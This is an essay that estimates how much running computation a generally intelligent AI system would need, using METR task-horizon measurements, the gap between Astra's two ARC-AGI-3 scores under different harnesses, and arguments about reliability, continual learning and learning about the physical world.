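Being able to do a wide range of short tasks would not be enough for general intelligence, because people also carry out projects that take days or months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in the expert's time, at which the curve passes 50%. The model may finish such a task much sooner than the expert.

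*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR can't determine a model's limit without tasks that the model fails.

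METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models including Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

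A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP in a 40-hour week. A model the size of Mistral Large 4 would have to process 1.4 billion tokens to use as much computation. Unless Astra is vastly larger, it could do a lot of reasoning and make many failed attempts at a week-long task and still use less computation than a person's brain would by this estimate.

People disagree about what such tasks show about ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's original tasks were unrealistic and that METR estimated how long humans take from a small, biased sample. METR had acknowledged that every task could be scored automatically, that none involved other agents, and that few penalised mistakes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that automatically scored tests will favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. He compares forecasts based on METR's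 horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

METR's newer tasks support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because no computer can check whether a research idea is good.

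More running compute doesn't necessarily help with this. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers had already cut the time needed to train a small language model from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run for computing. GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the older models achieved little or nothing.

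METR calculated the budget at which agents and people would produce equal improvements, which was at most $3,300 for any of the models. Agents would produce more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain, and Astra was not among the models. Still, if agents fall behind people as the budget grows, they are limited by more than the hardware they run on.

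### One model with two scores

The ARC-AGI-3 test addresses Chollet's objection that developers can give a system skill through training data. It consists of unfamiliar grid games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on progress through the levels and on how few actions the player needs compared with people. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

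ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for Astra on non-public games, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both scores used the same model but different harnesses, the software around the model. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps only the notes the model selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and summarises the record when it gets too long.

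| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The better score cost about $7,300 less. On the games and settings that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were 3.66 times faster. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher in the new harness with reasoning turned off than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning.

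OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the then-official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while using a sixth of the output tokens.

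In ARC Prize's official Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% on the private games, a large improvement on Sol's 7.8%. Astra's 99.9% came from a different harness, so comparing it with Sol's score is misleading. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the test with it.

The higher score matters more for estimating computing needs. With better record-keeping, Astra matched people at these games and used less running compute, whereas the Standard result alone might have suggested that it needed more.

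The table also shows that more reasoning doesn't always raise the cost. In both harnesses, Astra cost the least at its maximum reasoning setting, probably because it made fewer wasted moves when it thought for longer and so had fewer screens to process. However, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that gains from longer reasoning typically level off.

We can use the price of a run to make a rough estimate of the computation Astra used. The software developer Simon Willison gives its price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, the $18,817 spent on the 99.9% run would buy 376 million tokens of output or 1.9 billion of input. Suppose that Astra uses as much computation per token as Mistral Large 4 and that the private set has 50 games, twice as many as the public one. The computation per game is then

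376 million × 10^11 ÷ 50 ≈ 8 × 10^17 FLOP if all the tokens were output

1.9 billion × 10^11 ÷ 50 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP if all were input

ARC Prize's human testers tried about nine games in 90 minutes. To play that fast, Astra would need between 1.3 × 10^15 and 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. This is thousands of times the figure for a simple conversation and slightly above Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 for the brain.

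The result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Astra may be much larger than Mistral Large 4, but a good part of the bill may be for text that the model had already processed, which takes little new computation and for which Mistral charges a tenth of its normal input price. Still, the estimate suggests that when a current model learns something unfamiliar, it may use about as much computation as the brain, rather than far less.

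People were much cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per attempted game plus $5 for each game they completed, so the cost of Astra's best run would have paid for more than a thousand completed games. ARC Prize adds that the energy a brain uses per game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. That figure isn't fairly comparable with Astra's price, which also has to cover chips, buildings and profit.

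Astra can reduce its own computation by writing programs. In another harness, it could run code in a sandbox. For a maze game, it wrote a route finder, then added a program for fights with guards and another to predict where patrols would move. An ordinary search program can try thousands of routes with less arithmetic than Astra uses for a single token. Drexler expected something close to this, a system that builds narrow tools for new tasks, but here a single model built them while playing a game.

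### Whether these models are generally intelligent

The case for calling Astra generally intelligent, or nearly so, rests on its breadth and its performance on these games. In the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Before the test launched, the foundation expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more actions than people.

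Supporters can also argue that a machine does not have to be as good as people at everything, because working much faster and having read far more can make up for some weaknesses. If it can do most intellectual tasks, including new ones, it meets the definition of general intelligence used here, however it does them.

ARC Prize does not draw that conclusion. It defines general intelligence more strictly, as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but points out that the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. When it launched the test, it also said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

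If Astra is a general system, as its supporters say, then G, the smallest running compute for a general system, is no larger than what Astra uses. The rough estimate from the games would put G below about 10^17 FLOP/s, even if Astra is ten times the size of Mistral Large 4. G could be much lower, since nobody has spent very long trying to make such models small. If ARC Prize is right to hold off on calling Astra general, Astra's hardware sets no such limit, and what it implies about G depends on what the model lacks.

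One common answer is reliability. Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks fail unpredictably when a problem differs from their training data. Bennett wrote in 2025 that models such as GPT-4 struggle with novelty "and always will", because novelty means having few examples. Astra's results on unfamiliar games count against the "always", though small, tidy games may leave out the kinds of novelty that cause trouble. If the remaining failures are occasional slips, a developer could run several attempts and compare them, which might take about ten times as much compute. Extra attempts will mostly repeat the mistake if the model fails because it has misunderstood something.

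Another answer is that these models do not keep learning. A person who starts a job gets better at it for years, while a model's weights usually stay fixed after training. Anything the model picks up after that has to fit in its record of the conversation. At five tokens a second, Mistral Large 4's million tokens would hold about 56 hours of experience, or seven working days. Summaries can extend this, as they did for Astra, but each summary loses detail.

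A model could instead change its weights as it works. At the usual 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token, learning from everything once, at five tokens a second, would need only

6 × 52 billion × 5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s

Current methods, however, learn little from seeing something once. If each experience had to be rehearsed in, say, a thousand variations, the requirement would rise to 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Nobody knows how many variations would be needed, or whether any amount of rehearsal would let a model improve at a job without damaging what it had already learned. So if continual learning is the missing piece, adding it might take only a software change that needs little extra computation, or it might take about as much computation as the brain uses.

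Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has long argued that language models learn too little about the physical world to reach human-level intelligence. Dexterity alone is outside the definition used here, which covers intellectual tasks, but LeCun's point is that much ordinary reasoning depends on knowing how things move and break. A machine that had to learn this from live video would process far more data than one that reads. Suppose that it takes in ten images a second and represents each as 1,000 tokens. At 10^11 FLOP per token, that comes to

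10 × 1,000 × 10^11 = 10^15 FLOP/s

or 2,000 times the figure for reading. A design that handles images more economically would need less, and LeCun himself favours a different kind of model. On his view, the low cost of a text conversation says very little about the computation a general system needs, for much the same reason that Moravec thought sensing would take more hardware than reasoning.

The failures of judgement in METR's tests are harder to convert into an estimate in FLOP/s. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Perhaps a larger model would propose better experiments, or perhaps developers need a way to train judgement when nobody can check the answer for months. If the problem is training, today's chips might already be fast enough, but the experiments to find out could require a great deal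 of computation.
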